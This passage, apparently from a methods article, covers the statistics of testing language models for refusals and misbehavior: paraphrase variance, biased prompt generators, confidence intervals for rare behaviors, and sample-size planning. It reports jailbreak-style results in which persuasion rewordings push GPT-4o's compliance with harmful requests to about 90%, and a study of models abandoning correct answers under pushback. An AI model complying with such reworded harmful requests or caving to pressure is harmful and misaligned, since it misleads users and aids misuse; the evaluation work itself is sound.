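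Sclar and colleagues drew ten formats for each of 53 tasks. The median gap in accuracy between the best and worst formats was 7.5 points, and the largest, for Llama 2 13B, was 76 points. This gap grows with the number of formats, so it must be converted to a standard deviation before it can go into a variance formula. If accuracies are roughly normal, the best and worst of ten formats are about 3.1 standard deviations apart on average, so a gap of 7.5 points corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2.4 points. For GPT-3.5, they searched 320 formats and found a median gap of 6.4 points. On the same assumption, the extremes of 320 draws are about 5.8 standard deviations apart, so the standard deviation is about 1.1 points.

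These models are now outdated, and the main results rely on the rigid scoring that Hua and colleagues later found to inflate differences between templates. The population is also narrow. It is relevant to a developer choosing a layout for a classification task, but chat users rarely separate fields with vertical bars.

Rewording prompts makes the population broader and harder to define. *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models on 39 tasks, for about 6.5 million instances in all. GPT-3.5 wrote most of the instructions. It either rephrased the original or described the task and then wrote instructions for it, in one call or in three. This gave more than 200 paraphrases per task. People checked all of them and judged 90% correct on one benchmark and 84% on another.

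Tiny edits had large effects on these older models. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" in an instruction to write a word without a given letter lowered the accuracy of one version of Flan-T5 by 28 points on average and raised that of a larger version by 46.

In a smaller test of four OpenAI models on ten tasks, the original instruction beat the estimated average of its paraphrases in 72.5% of cases, and for the oldest model its average advantage was 21 points. The benchmark's designers may have polished the original, the models may have seen it in training, or some of the paraphrases may have been worse. Whatever the reason, a tester shouldn't count a seed as a random draw from its own paraphrases.

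### Mutations of unsafe requests

Xie and colleagues turned each of their 440 requests into 20 "linguistic mutations", adding 8,800 prompts. GPT-4 rewrote the requests in six writing styles (such as slang, misspellings or technical terms) and with five persuasion techniques. Software encoded them in four ways and translated them into five other languages. The averages and standard deviations below are calculated from the published results for the May 2024 version of GPT-4o.

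| Wording | Average compliance | Standard deviation between wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Original commands | 30% | |
| 6 writing styles | 40% | 7 points |
| 5 persuasion techniques | 90% | 5 points |
| 4 codes | 25% | 23 points |
| 5 languages | 30% | 2 points |
| All 20 mutations | 47% | 28 points |

Xie and colleagues compiled these 20 mutations from earlier papers rather than sampling them from a larger population, and a list with ten persuasion techniques would have given a higher average. The 47% therefore doesn't estimate how often GPT-4o complied with harmful requests in general, and the 28 points don't measure how much wording matters. Persuasion adds a purpose or an authority to the request, which makes it a framing. The 7 points for writing styles are much closer to the 6 points that *Talked Out of the Truth* found between paraphrases of one kind of pressure, although slang and technical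 terms change more than a close paraphrase would.

Putting a prompt into code can also change what a refusal means. Compliance in Morse code was 10%, but many models answered encoded requests with nonsense, which the judge counts as a refusal. A low compliance rate on encoded prompts may mean only that the model couldn't read them.

### Templates from real prompts

Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) built the prompt templates in *IssueBench* from messages that people had typed to chatbots. They collected 1.77 million opening messages from five datasets of chatbot conversations and filtered them down to 8,700 that asked for help writing about a political issue. Four annotators replaced the issue with a placeholder and removed any phrase that took a side, but kept the original spelling, punctuation and capitalization. One resulting template is "write me a poeem about [ISSUE]".

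The annotators produced 5,362 templates, of which 3,916 were unique. Combining the unique templates with 212 issues, each in neutral, positive and negative versions, gives 2.49 million prompts. For the experiments, Röttger and colleagues removed near-duplicates, leaving 2,475 templates, and drew 1,000 of those at random.

This set has the best claim of any described here to represent real wordings, but it covers only people who wrote in English to a handful of chatbots whose logs became public, in messages of 10 to 1,000 characters. Removing duplicates also gives a wording that hundreds of people used the same weight as one that a single person used. That helps if the goal is variety, but estimating the rate that users encounter requires weighting each template by how often it occurred. Pairing every template with every issue also produces combinations that hardly anyone would type, such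 as a request for a rap about cryptocurrency regulation.

*IssueBench* measures the stance of a model's writing. Most models almost never refused its prompts when the issue was neutral, so the results provide little evidence about refusals. But the study collected five responses to each prompt, so researchers could use its data to separate the variance between real templates from sampling noise. A similar set of harmful requests would be harder to build, because few requests in public logs are harmful.

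### The missing "Are you sure?"

Even careful handwritten paraphrases can change what a prompt asks for. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, asked eight open models trivia questions and then pushed back, to see whether the models would give up correct answers. The pushback was either plain doubt, an appeal to authority, an emotional appeal or social pressure, and each kind had five wordings. A fixed rule assigned one of the five wordings to each question, so all the models saw the same text.

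The researchers used five wordings for each kind of pushback because their earlier study had used only one. In that study, Llama 3.2 1B seemed far more vulnerable to emotional pushback than to plain doubt, with an odds ratio of 4.0. With five wordings and a larger pool of questions, the odds ratio was 0.86 and not statistically significant.

A model can switch to a wrong answer, or it can abandon its answer without giving another. Responses were labeled as abandonment in 0.9% of cases with the original wording, and in 25% to 30% with three of the new wordings. Anyone who accepted these labels without checking them would have estimated a standard deviation between paraphrases of more than 10 percentage points.

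When Aamir and Bin Adil read the responses, they found that the three wordings had lost the request to reconsider. For plain doubt, the original sentence was "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and one replacement was "That doesn't sound right to me". Without the request, the models often responded to the framing. For example, a model told that its friends disagreed might reply that it had no friends.

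Aamir and Bin Adil decided against rewriting the three sentences and rerunning the test. They had registered the wordings in advance, and registration is supposed to prevent researchers from adjusting prompts after seeing how models respond. A researcher who may replace any wording that produces odd results can make almost any effect of wording disappear. They kept all the responses and had a judge recheck the abandoned answers, separating real withdrawals from replies that only disputed the premise. Depending on the model, 50% to 99% of the abandoned answers only disputed the premise. The number of switches to wrong answers, which was their main measure, didn't change.

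This seems the right decision, since the new labels correct the count without changing the sample. Whether the three wordings belonged in the set is still open. They failed as paraphrases of "Are you sure?", but they look quite realistic as examples of how people object to an answer, because many people just say that something sounds wrong. If the population is real pushback, a model that replies by discussing its lack of friends is showing behavior that its users will see. A tester can avoid part of the problem by trying her wordings on a few questions and a model outside the study before she finalizes them.

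### Variants that are too alike

Paraphrases from one generator may share features that affect the tested model, such as being polite or being complete sentences. Suppose the variance between real wordings is 0.02, but 0.015 of that comes from features that all of the generator's variants share. A tester who uses 50 variants observes a variance of 0.005 and calculates that wording adds a standard error of 1 percentage point to her estimate. The true figure is about 12 points, and more variants from the same generator won't reduce it.

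One way to check how much paraphrases vary is to measure linguistic features of the text. *Predicting LLM Performance from Prompt Linguistic Features* (2026) had a model rewrite 100 pairs of definitions to lower, keep or raise each of 30 linguistic measures, then compared the spread of those measures in the originals and in the 9,000 variants. Smaller models had failed to vary even the number of words and sentences consistently.

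Paraphrases with varied wording can still share a feature that affects the model's behavior, so the tester should also get them from several sources, such as two unrelated language models, back-translation and a few people. If the behavior rate differs between sources by more than sampling noise would explain, she should cluster by source.

If all the paraphrases score higher than the original wording, or all score lower, they may have something in common that the original lacks. *AlienBench* (2026), which scores how novel models' imaginary alien creatures are, uses five handwritten paraphrases that replace only the verb and the words for the creature and the planet. Mistral Large 4 scored 5.16 with the original wording and between 5.27 and 7.97 with the paraphrases. However, the original would score lowest of the six wordings one time in six by chance, and this was the model whose scores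 varied most. Each wording also had only ten responses.

### Variants that change the request

A few faulty paraphrases can add more variance than all the good ones together. Suppose a model complies with 20% of requests to write a phishing email, but one paraphrase in ten is instead a request to explain phishing, and the model complies with 80% of those. The measured compliance rate rises to 26%, and the faulty paraphrases add 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.6² = 0.032 to the variance between prompts, about eight times the variance between close paraphrases in *Talked Out of the Truth*.

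Mizrahi and colleagues rejected 10% to 16% of their paraphrases, so one faulty paraphrase in ten is realistic. Including the rejected ones hardly changed the ranking of models, and they concluded that testers may not need to check paraphrases by hand. That is reasonable for rankings, because a faulty instruction tends to lower every model's score. But faulty paraphrases can shift a behavior rate or the variance between prompts without changing any ranks, so the conclusion doesn't extend to estimates of either.

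A high average similarity rating is weak evidence that every paraphrase keeps the same meaning. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), three annotators rated whether pairs of judging instructions required the same task, and the average was 76 out of 100. That could mean that all the pairs were fairly similar, or that three quarters were identical in meaning and the rest were not. The variants also differed in framing, since only some gave the judge a role.

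A tester can measure how many faulty paraphrases a checker misses by adding known faulty ones to the set. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) has a model write three kinds of rewrite of a text, one that keeps every person, event and action, one that drops a single one of these, and one that may drop any number. With rewrites like these in the set, the tester can measure what share of altered requests the checker catches and what share of faithful ones it rejects. A checker is too lenient if it catches the third kind but misses rewrites that drop a single element.

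A second checker also helps. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a study of models trained on paraphrased text, kept paraphrases that one language model scored above 0.95 for fidelity, then had another model score them. The share the second model rejects estimates how many bad paraphrases the first one missed. For some texts, the researchers told the second model to look for hedges that weaken a statement, since a general question about meaning can miss these. But two language models may miss the same errors, so people should still read a random sample.

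As another safeguard, Xie and colleagues judge every response against the original request. If a paraphrase has become harmless, a helpful answer to it counts as a refusal, so the error inflates the refusal rate instead of the rate of harmful compliance.

### Generators that filter the set

A generator can also leave out wordings by refusing to paraphrase a prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) used Grok 3 to rewrite 313 harmful requests, and xAI's software refused four of them because of biological risk. Ordinary questions rarely cause refusals. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), the generator refused 31 of 53,966 benchmark questions, or about 0.06%.

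Losing four requests in 313 can change the overall rate by at most about 1.3 percentage points, but it could remove most of a small category. The tested model would probably also refuse the requests that the generator refused. The tester should record every refusal by the generator, produce the missing paraphrases by hand or by back-translation, and compare the tested model's refusal rates on the seeds that the generator accepted and those it refused.

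A generator that softens requests, for example by turning "steal" into "obtain", is harder to catch. Testers can check for this by showing judges each seed next to its variant, in random order and without labels, and asking which sounds more harmful. If the judges pick the seed much more than half the time, the generator is softening the requests. Some studies deliberately change how harmful a request sounds. Anonto and colleagues softened or hardened keywords as one of their four ways of rewriting, and kept only variants that automatic classifiers gave a risk score between 0.30 and 0.70. Their set therefore represents prompts that look moderately risky, and a refusal rate measured on it shouldn't be taken as the rate for harmless prompts in general.

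Paraphrasing instructions can also restrict the style of the prompts. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) instructs OpenAI's o3 to keep the task the same but also to "improve clarity and structure". This makes sense for researchers who want good instructions for labeling data. But a tester who wants to know how a model responds to the public most needs the muddled and misspelled prompts that this instruction removes.

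These differences can matter a lot for rare behavior. In the study that used Grok 3, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful response at least once in 100 tries to 11% of the original requests. For the most harmful rewrite of each request, the share was 61%. The 61% doesn't describe a typical rewrite, because part of the increase comes from choosing the worst of several rewrites, each with its own 100 tries. But a study whose generator left out the blunt or odd wordings could have missed much of that risk.

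### Comparing paraphrases with real wordings

Reviewers who read prompts one at a time can't tell whether a set is representative. In *OpenSafeIntent*, annotators found that 92.8% of the prompts sounded human. A set of 100 polite, well-punctuated questions could pass the same review, although a random sample of 100 people wouldn't all write that way. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) therefore compares distributions. It annotates 1,000 real conversations and their simulated counterparts on eight dimensions, including message length, language and errors, and checks whether each feature is equally common in both sets.

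Language models' imitations of user messages are still easy to tell from real ones. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) compared 998 real messages with a language model's versions of the same messages. A judge scored how much each resembled a user's writing on a scale from 1 to 5. The real messages averaged 4.07 and the imitations 2.94. The largest gap was in how they paced information.

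Matching the style isn't strictly necessary, because a tester needs paraphrases that produce the same behavior as real wordings. She can test that directly:

1. Define the population, such as customers of one company who ask for help with an account.
2. Collect real messages that make the requests in question. If no logs exist, describe each situation to a varied group of people and have them write the message themselves.
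3. Generate a paraphrase of each message in the usual way, send both versions to the model, and average the differences in the behavior rate.
4. For some of the requests, collect several real wordings and several generated ones, sample each at least twice, and compare the variance between wordings in the two groups.

If the variance is 0.02 between wordings and 0.08 between repeated responses, the difference between a paraphrase and a real wording of one request has a variance of 2 × (0.02 + 0.08) = 0.20. With 400 requests, the 95% interval for the average difference would be about ±4.4 percentage points. If both ends of the interval are close to zero and the paraphrases and real wordings have similar variances, the paraphrases can replace real wordings in tests of that behavior and that model. If only the averages agree, the researcher can report the rate but not how much it varies across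 wordings.

Nobody seems to have published this comparison for refusals. It also can't cover attackers, who keep rewording a request until something works. A random sample of what people usually write would miss the wordings they end up with.

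## Which intervals hold with few prompts or rates near zero

Checking paraphrases and collecting real messages is slow, so many tests have only a few dozen independent prompts, and a well-behaved model may misbehave on none of them. Clustered standard errors and hierarchical models give similar intervals for the average rate when there are plenty of prompts and the behavior is common, but they can disagree widely when there is little data. In the earlier test of four prompts, clustered standard errors gave an interval of 0% to 100%, while the beta-binomial model gave about 10% to 74%.

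The narrower interval is better only if intervals calculated the same way contain the true rate as often as they should. Statisticians check this by simulating thousands of tests with a known behavior rate and measuring coverage, the share of intervals that contain that rate. For 95% intervals, coverage should be about 95%. If it is lower, the method makes the estimate look more precise than it is, and if it is much higher, the intervals are wider than necessary.

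### Why the normal interval fails

The textbook interval is p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1−p̂)/n). It assumes that the estimate follows a bell curve around the true rate, and its width is calculated from the observed rate. With few events, the bell curve is a poor approximation and the calculated width is unreliable. If a model complies with 2 of 50 unrelated prompts, sent once each, the interval runs from −1.4% to 9.4%. If it complies with none, the interval runs from 0% to 0%, even though 50 refusals don't prove that the model never complies.

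If the true compliance rate is 2%, 36% of tests with 50 prompts will contain no compliant response, and the normal-approximation (Wald) interval will then have zero width. The 95% interval therefore contains the true rate only about 64% of the time. Bootstrapping has the same problem, because every resample of 50 refusals also contains only refusals.

Anglin found the same problem in simulations of classifier performance. With fewer than 50 observations and a true proportion close to 1, the normal interval's coverage was often below 90% and sometimes 60% or less. The ordinary bootstrap rarely reached 95% coverage at a true proportion of 0.95. By symmetry, the same is true of a 5% behavior rate.

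### Four better intervals for independent responses

The Wilson interval calculates the standard error from each candidate rate instead of from the observed one. It contains every rate that lies within 1.96 of its own standard errors of the observed rate. With x events in n responses and z = 1.96, solving for the two ends gives

(x + z²/2)/(n + z²) ± z√(np̂(1−p̂) + z²/4)/(n + z²)

The center of the 95% Wilson interval is the rate we would get after adding about two events and two non-events to the data. For 2 events in 50, the center is 3.92/53.84, or 7.3%, and the interval is 1.1% to 13.5%.

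The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. Its lower end is the rate at which two or more events would have a 2.5% probability, and its upper end is the rate at which two or fewer events would have that probability. Here the interval runs from 0.5% to 13.7%.

The Bayesian interval comes from a beta posterior. Starting from a uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), the tester adds the 2 events and 48 non-events to get Beta(3, 49). The middle 95% of that distribution runs from 1.2% to 13.5%.

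When a test records no events, the rule of three gives a quick upper bound on the event rate μ. The chance of seeing no events in n independent responses is (1−μ)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when μ is about 3/n. If all 50 responses are refusals, the tester can be 95% confident that the compliance rate is below 6%. Solving for n instead gives Kaur's figure of 299 prompts for a harm rate of 1%.

| Method | 2 events in 50 | 0 events in 50 |
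|---|---|---|
| Normal | −1.4% to 9.4% | 0% to 0% |
| Wilson | 1.1% to 13.5% | 0% to 7.1% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.5% to 13.7% | 0% to 7.1% |
| Beta posterior | 1.2% to 13.5% | 0.05% to 7.0% |
| Rule of three | | 0% to 6% |

(The rule of three gives a lower bound than the others because it puts the whole 5% risk of error on one side.)

With 50 prompts and a true rate of 2%, the Wilson and beta 95% intervals contain the true rate 92% of the time, and the Clopper-Pearson interval contains it 98% of the time. Wilson's coverage moves above and below 95% as the true rate changes, while Clopper-Pearson's never drops below 95%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or beta intervals because Clopper-Pearson is usually wider than necessary. For a claim that a dangerous behavior is rare, Clopper-Pearson's guaranteed coverage seems worth the extra width.

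### One hundred refusals out of 100

In *SomaliBench Eval*, the study of refusals in English and Somali, Khalid Yusuf Dahir sent 100 harmful requests in each language to four small open models, once each at temperature 0. Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B refused all 100 English requests, so every bootstrap sample gave a refusal rate of 100% and the bootstrap interval had no width. For those two results Dahir used the Wilson interval instead, which runs from 96% to 100%. The data are therefore consistent with either model answering almost 4% of similar requests.

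He kept the bootstrap for the other rates, including some that were also near 0% or 100%. Aya 23 8B refused 5 of the 100 Somali requests, for which the bootstrap gives 1% to 10% and Wilson would give 2% to 11%. Using Wilson for every rate would have been simpler and would have kept the choice of method from depending on the result. The choice doesn't affect the main finding, because the gaps between English and Somali ranged from 40 to 93 percentage points.

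### When responses share prompts

All of these intervals assume independent trials. Dahir collected one response per prompt and removed near-duplicates, so the assumption is reasonable there. It fails when a tester samples each prompt several times or phrases each request in several ways.

Anglin's solution is to keep the Wilson formula but replace n with a smaller number:

n* = n/[1 + (m−1)ρ] × (1.96/t)²

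The first part is the effective sample size. The second adjusts for having few clusters, where t comes from Student's t distribution with k−1 degrees of freedom. Suppose a tester collects four responses to each of 50 unrelated prompts, the model complies in 40 of the 200 responses, and ρ is 0.5. The effective sample size is 80, and the second part lowers it to 76. The Wilson interval is then 12.6% to 30.3%, compared with 15.0% to 26.1% if the tester treats all 200 responses as independent.

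Anglin tested these corrections on simulated texts grouped by author, with an average success rate of 90% and an intraclass correlation of about 0.1. With 20 authors and about 30 texts from each, a simplified Wilson interval contained the true success rate in 93.0% of simulations using the effective sample size alone, and in 94.7% using both corrections. To keep the bootstraps from collapsing, Anglin added an imaginary author with one success and one failure. Coverage was then 91.7% for the cluster bootstrap and 94.7% for the hierarchical bootstrap, which also resamples texts within authors.

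Bootstrap intervals can miss the true value far too often when a level of resampling is left out. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) simulated tests of AI agents that operate a computer, with success rates mostly near 0% or 100%, as in real results. A bootstrap that resampled only repeated runs had 17% coverage for the overall score. Resampling every level, including the scenarios, raised coverage to 95%.

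If a test records no events, the tester can't estimate the intraclass correlation ρ, because every response is the same. She can still get a safe upper bound on the event rate by counting prompts instead of responses. Suppose a model refuses each of 50 unrelated prompts four times. The chance that it refuses a prompt four times in a row is never higher than the chance that it refuses once, so the rule of three holds with n = 50 whatever ρ is. The upper bound on the compliance rate is therefore 3/50 = 6%, not 3/200 = 1.5%. If the 50 prompts are ten requests in five wordings each, n is 10 and the exact bound is 26%. A value of ρ from an earlier, similar test would give a tighter bound, but only if it applies to the new prompts.

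### The simulations in favor of hierarchical models

Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true success rates, evenly spread between 0 and 1, and simulated 200 tests for each rate at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). With independent questions, the Wilson and beta intervals had close to the right coverage at every size. The normal and bootstrap intervals contained the true rate too rarely. Even with 100 questions, the 95% normal interval contained it only 92.5% of the time, on average over all the true rates, most of which are far from 0 and 1.

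Another simulation grouped questions into clusters, each with its own success rate drawn from a beta distribution. Intervals based on clustered standard errors had too little coverage in small tests, as did those from every method that ignored the clusters. Only the beta-binomial model's intervals had the right coverage at every test size.

The Bayesian intervals were certain to have the right average coverage in those simulations, because the data came from the same model and priors that the Bayesian analysis assumed. Bowyer and colleagues also ran more informative simulations, in which the overall rate didn't follow the prior. They concentrated it around 17%, 50% or 83%, or fixed it at 50%, 80% or 95%. The beta-binomial intervals still had close to ideal coverage, and the other methods still performed poorly in small tests.

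Even in these checks, the differences between clusters always followed a beta distribution whose spread came from the prior used in the analysis. The simulations therefore don't show how the intervals perform if the model always refuses most prompts and complies 60% of the time on the rest, or if the true rate is 0.1%. They also didn't include small-sample corrections for clustered errors. Bowyer and colleagues wrote that they knew of no readily available non-Bayesian method for clustered data of this kind, but Anglin's adjusted Wilson interval is one, built on survey methods from 1998.

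To compare two models on the same questions, they recommend a Bayesian method that allows for correlation between the models' answers. In small tests, its intervals had much better coverage than the usual paired interval.

### Corrections for few clusters

With few clusters, clustered standard errors are too small on average, which the k/(k−1) factor corrects. They are also noisy, and the t distribution's multiplier is larger than the usual 1.96 to allow for standard errors that come out too low by chance. *Bootstrap-Based Improvements for Inference with Clustered Errors* (Cameron, Gelbach and Miller, 2007) reports simulations with 5 to 30 clusters. Tests that should have produced false positives 5% of the time produced them about 10% of the time with the usual clustered standard errors, and 43% to 50% of the time with standard errors that ignored the clusters.

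Another correction, the jackknife, recalculates the estimate with each cluster left out in turn and measures how much the estimate changes. For a plain average over equally sampled prompts, it gives the same result as the k/(k−1) factor, so it is mainly useful for regressions and unequal clusters.

Cameron and colleagues recommend the wild cluster bootstrap. For a behavior rate, it works like this:

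1. Choose a candidate rate, such as 30%, and subtract it from every label.
2. For each prompt, flip a coin to decide whether to reverse the signs of all its deviations.
3. Divide the average deviation by its clustered standard error.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. Reject the candidate if the ratio in the real data is more extreme than in 95% of the repetitions.
5. Try other candidates. The interval consists of all those that survive.

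The method doesn't need the multiplier of 1.96 because it compares the real ratio with ratios that have the same noisy standard error. Its false-positive rate in the simulations was close to 5%. It also did well when Cameron and colleagues tested for the effects of imaginary policy changes in real wage data from as few as six US states.

The method still needs a minimum number of clusters. With four prompts, there are only 16 patterns of signs, and reversing every sign gives an equally extreme ratio, so the p-value can't be lower than 2/16, or 12.5%. Because that is above 5%, a 95% interval can't exclude any value. With six prompts, the lowest possible p-value is 2/64, or 3.1%, which is below 5%.

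None of these corrections solves the problem of rare behavior. Suppose a tester has ten prompts and the model either always or never complies with each. If half of the prompts in the population produce compliance, standard clustered errors cover the true rate 89% of the time, and the k/(k−1) factor and t distribution raise this to 98%. If one prompt in ten does, coverage is 65% with or without the corrections. The other 35% of tests contain no compliant response, and then the clustered standard error is zero, however the tester adjusts it. The wild bootstrap collapses too, because dividing by that zero makes every candidate rate above 0% look infinitely far from the data. (The main simulations by Cameron and colleagues used continuous outcomes, which don't have this problem.)

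A hierarchical model still gives a usable interval in this case. With ten prompts, five samples each and no compliance, the beta-binomial model with the priors from Bowyer and colleagues gives an upper limit of about 21%. Clopper-Pearson gives 31% if the tester counts the ten prompts and 7% if she wrongly counts the 50 responses. The hierarchical interval is narrower than the prompt-level Clopper-Pearson interval because its prior allows for some variation between responses to the same prompt. If each prompt is either always refused or always complied with, 21% is slightly too low, because ten randomly chosen prompts would all be refused 5.6% of the time even if the true compliance rate were 25%.

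### The ICML comparison

*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, compares naive intervals, a bootstrap of single items, a cluster bootstrap and hierarchical Bayesian models on question-answering benchmarks and a test for AI agents. The first two methods did not account for the structure of the data and gave biased estimates, which could make models look significantly different when they weren't. The cluster bootstrap's estimates shifted substantially with the amount of data. On the agent test, the hierarchical model's estimates of how much reasoning effort helps were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than the cluster bootstrap's.

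The comparison appears to come from the team behind *HiBayES*, who have a stake in the result. It uses their software package, and the program of the July 2026 ICML workshop *Statistical Frameworks for Uncertainty in Agentic Systems* lists the same five researchers as the original paper by Luettgau and colleagues.

Stable estimates can also have poor coverage. A method that reported 20% for every model would be perfectly stable. Partial pooling makes estimates more stable by design, whether or not the prior is right, because an estimate that gets three quarters of its weight from a prior or from other groups moves only a quarter as far as the data do. The cluster bootstrap's estimate is the observed average, which should vary more when data are scarce. Its interval needs to be wide enough to allow for that variation, and some evidence suggests it isn't. Qiu found 85% coverage on math tests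 built from ten templates.

Other evidence for hierarchical models also concerns accuracy or fit rather than coverage. Llewellyn and colleagues reduced their prediction error by grouping similar prompts. *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, another ICML paper, found that a beta-binomial model fits repeated runs of a math test and an agent test much better than a binomial model does, and that standard approaches substantially understate uncertainty. A well-fitting model is more likely to have good coverage, but confirming this requires a coverage test.

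### Choosing an interval

The cutoffs in this table are rough.

| Situation | Suitable interval |
|---|---|
| Unrelated prompts, one response each | Wilson, or Clopper-Pearson if understating the rate would be dangerous |
| No events | Rule of three or its exact version, counting independent prompts or requests |
| Several responses per prompt, low or high rate | Wilson with n reduced for clustering and for few clusters |
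| More than 30 clusters, middling rate | Clustered standard errors |
| 6 to 30 clusters, middling rate | Clustered standard errors with the t distribution, or the wild cluster bootstrap |
| Fewer than six clusters | Hierarchical model with several priors, shown next to the result for each cluster |
| Rates for single prompts | Hierarchical model |

No published study seems to have compared the coverage of all these methods on real refusals or misbehavior. A researcher could do this with a small open model by collecting 50 responses to each of 2,000 prompts and treating the average over all 100,000 responses as the true rate. She would then draw thousands of small tests from this pool, each with 5 to 50 prompts and one to five responses per prompt, and compute every interval for each test. Drawing prompts with replacement would keep the size of the pool from affecting the results. She would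 need several behaviors, with rates from about 50% down to 0.5%, and should report the width of the intervals as well as their coverage. Because the distribution of p_i would come from a real model, the hierarchical model would no longer have the advantage of data simulated from its own assumptions.

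## More prompts or more samples: planning the size of a test

Adding a prompt reduces both the prompt-level and sample-level parts of the variance, while sampling an existing prompt again reduces only the sample-level part. If new prompts cost nothing, a tester would use each one only once, but writing a prompt and checking that it makes the intended request can cost more than calling the model again and having a judge label the response. The best number of samples per prompt depends on these two costs and on the intraclass correlation ρ.

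### The best number of samples per prompt

Suppose a new prompt costs c₁ and a response costs c₂. A test with k prompts and m samples of each costs k(c₁ + mc₂), so a budget B pays for B/(c₁ + mc₂) prompts. Putting that number into the variance formula gives

Var(estimate) = (σ_b² + σ_w²/m)(c₁ + mc₂)/B

Multiplying out the brackets gives four terms, and only two of them depend on m. One is mσ_b²c₂, which grows with m, and the other is σ_w²c₁/m, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal. Since σ_w²/σ_b² is (1−ρ)/ρ, that happens at

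m = √[(c₁/c₂)(1−ρ)/ρ]

If a prompt costs four times as much as a response, the best m is about 9 at ρ = 0.05, 2 at ρ = 0.5 and 1 at ρ = 0.9. (At 0.9 the formula gives 0.67, but every prompt needs at least one response.) The best m doesn't depend on the budget, so a tester with more money should buy more prompts and keep m the same. According to *Agentic RAG Evaluation* (2026), Bodoff and Li derived similar rules from generalizability theory for research on search engines.

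At the ρ of 0.93 calculated earlier for GPT-5.5's refusals, sampling each prompt a second time is worthwhile only if a new prompt costs more than about 27 responses. A machine-written paraphrase rarely costs that much, though a request that experts write and review might. In tests of AI agents, a single response can cost more than the prompt, which further favors taking one sample per prompt.

In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 recent programming problems, at a temperature of 0.3, to measure how much repetition helps. The models' ρ ranged from 0.59 to 0.95. On average, a model passed all five times or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. Even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the median model's confidence interval by only 14%, and the most variable model's by 23%.

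They use the same formula for m and conclude that repeated sampling becomes worthwhile once a problem costs more than about 3.5 times as much as a response. The formula gives m = 1 at that ratio, but the number of samples must be a whole number. With their variances, two samples per problem are better than one only when a problem costs more than about 7 times as much as a response.

The exact choice of m has little effect on the width of the interval. In their test, five runs would be the best number if a problem cost 88 times as much as a response. If problems cost ten times that, using five runs would make the interval 1.3% wider than the best design would, and if they cost a tenth as much, 9% wider.

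The gain can be larger when a good allocation is compared with a careless one. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) presents a method for dividing a fixed budget between new tasks and repeated runs. On LiveCodeBench, another coding test, with 1,100 responses per model configuration, the method gave narrower intervals than uniform random sampling for 15 of 16 configurations. The median reduction in width was 30.6%.

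### How many prompts for a given margin of error

For a 95% margin of error E, the tester needs

k = 1.96² × (σ_b² + σ_w²/m)/E²

In the running example, the compliance rate is 20%, ρ = 0.5, and the between-prompt and within-prompt variances are both 0.08. The tester wants a margin of error of 5 percentage points, and a prompt costs as much as four responses.

| Samples per prompt | Prompts | Responses | Total cost, in responses |
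|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 246 | 246 | 1,230 |
| 2 | 185 | 370 | 1,110 |
| 3 | 164 | 492 | 1,148 |
| 5 | 148 | 740 | 1,332 |
| 10 | 136 | 1,360 | 1,904 |

Two samples per prompt are cheapest, as the formula predicts. However many samples each prompt gets, the test needs at least 123 prompts to average out the prompt-level variance. Halving the margin to 2.5 points would quadruple every number in the table.

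These are numbers of independent prompts. If the tester has ten requests and rewords each of them 20 times, she doesn't have 200.

### When to sample a prompt again

Even if one sample per prompt gives the most precise average, the tester needs at least two samples of some prompts to estimate ρ. Without ρ, she can't plan the next test or give an interval for just the prompts she tested. Zhou and colleagues think estimating ρ is the main reason to repeat runs on their benchmark. In their data, two or three runs on half of the problems estimated ρ for the other half with an average error of 0.09 to 0.11, and using all five runs only reduced the error to 0.08.

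She also needs repeated samples if she wants to estimate the rates for particular prompts. Estimating one prompt's compliance rate to within 10 percentage points takes about 62 samples if the rate is near 20%, and 97 if it is near 50%.

Finally, she may run out of prompts, as in the MMLU experiment in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, where the strategy of always adding questions stopped improving once it had used them all. With 40 requests and the variances above, the standard error is 6.3 points with one sample each, 5.0 with four, and 4.5 with an unlimited number. Miller advises adding samples only until σ_w²/m is much smaller than σ_b². In his example, where success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, two answers per question cut the variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number can cut it by more than two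 thirds. Real tests with more prompts near 0% or 100% gain less from repeated samples. For the median model in the coding test, they could cut the variance by at most a quarter.

If requests are scarce but new wordings are easy to produce, sending a new paraphrase is better than resending the old one. Suppose the variance is 0.06 between requests, 0.02 between wordings of a request and 0.08 between repeated responses to the same wording. With four samples of one wording, the variance of a request's average result is 0.06 + 0.02 + 0.08/4 = 0.10. With one sample of each of four wordings, it is 0.06 + (0.02 + 0.08)/4 = 0.085. The second design uses the same number of responses and also shows the tester how the model responds to a wider range of wordings.

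### Detecting a difference between two models

To compare two models on the same prompts, the tester first chooses δ, the smallest difference in rates that she wants to be able to detect. Miller gives the number of prompts as

k = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ_A²/m + σ_B²/m)/δ²

Here σ_A² and σ_B² are the sample-level variances of the two models, and ω² is the variance across prompts of the true difference between their behavior probabilities. The 1.96 limits false positives to 5%. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, which is an 80% chance of finding a significant difference if the true difference is δ.

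Suppose both models have the variances of the running example, and their compliance probabilities correlate at 0.75 across prompts. Then ω² is 0.08 + 0.08 − 2 × 0.06 = 0.04. To detect a difference of 5 points with one response per prompt from each model, the tester needs 7.85 × 0.20/0.0025 = 628 prompts. If each model got its own set of prompts, she would need 1,005 per model.

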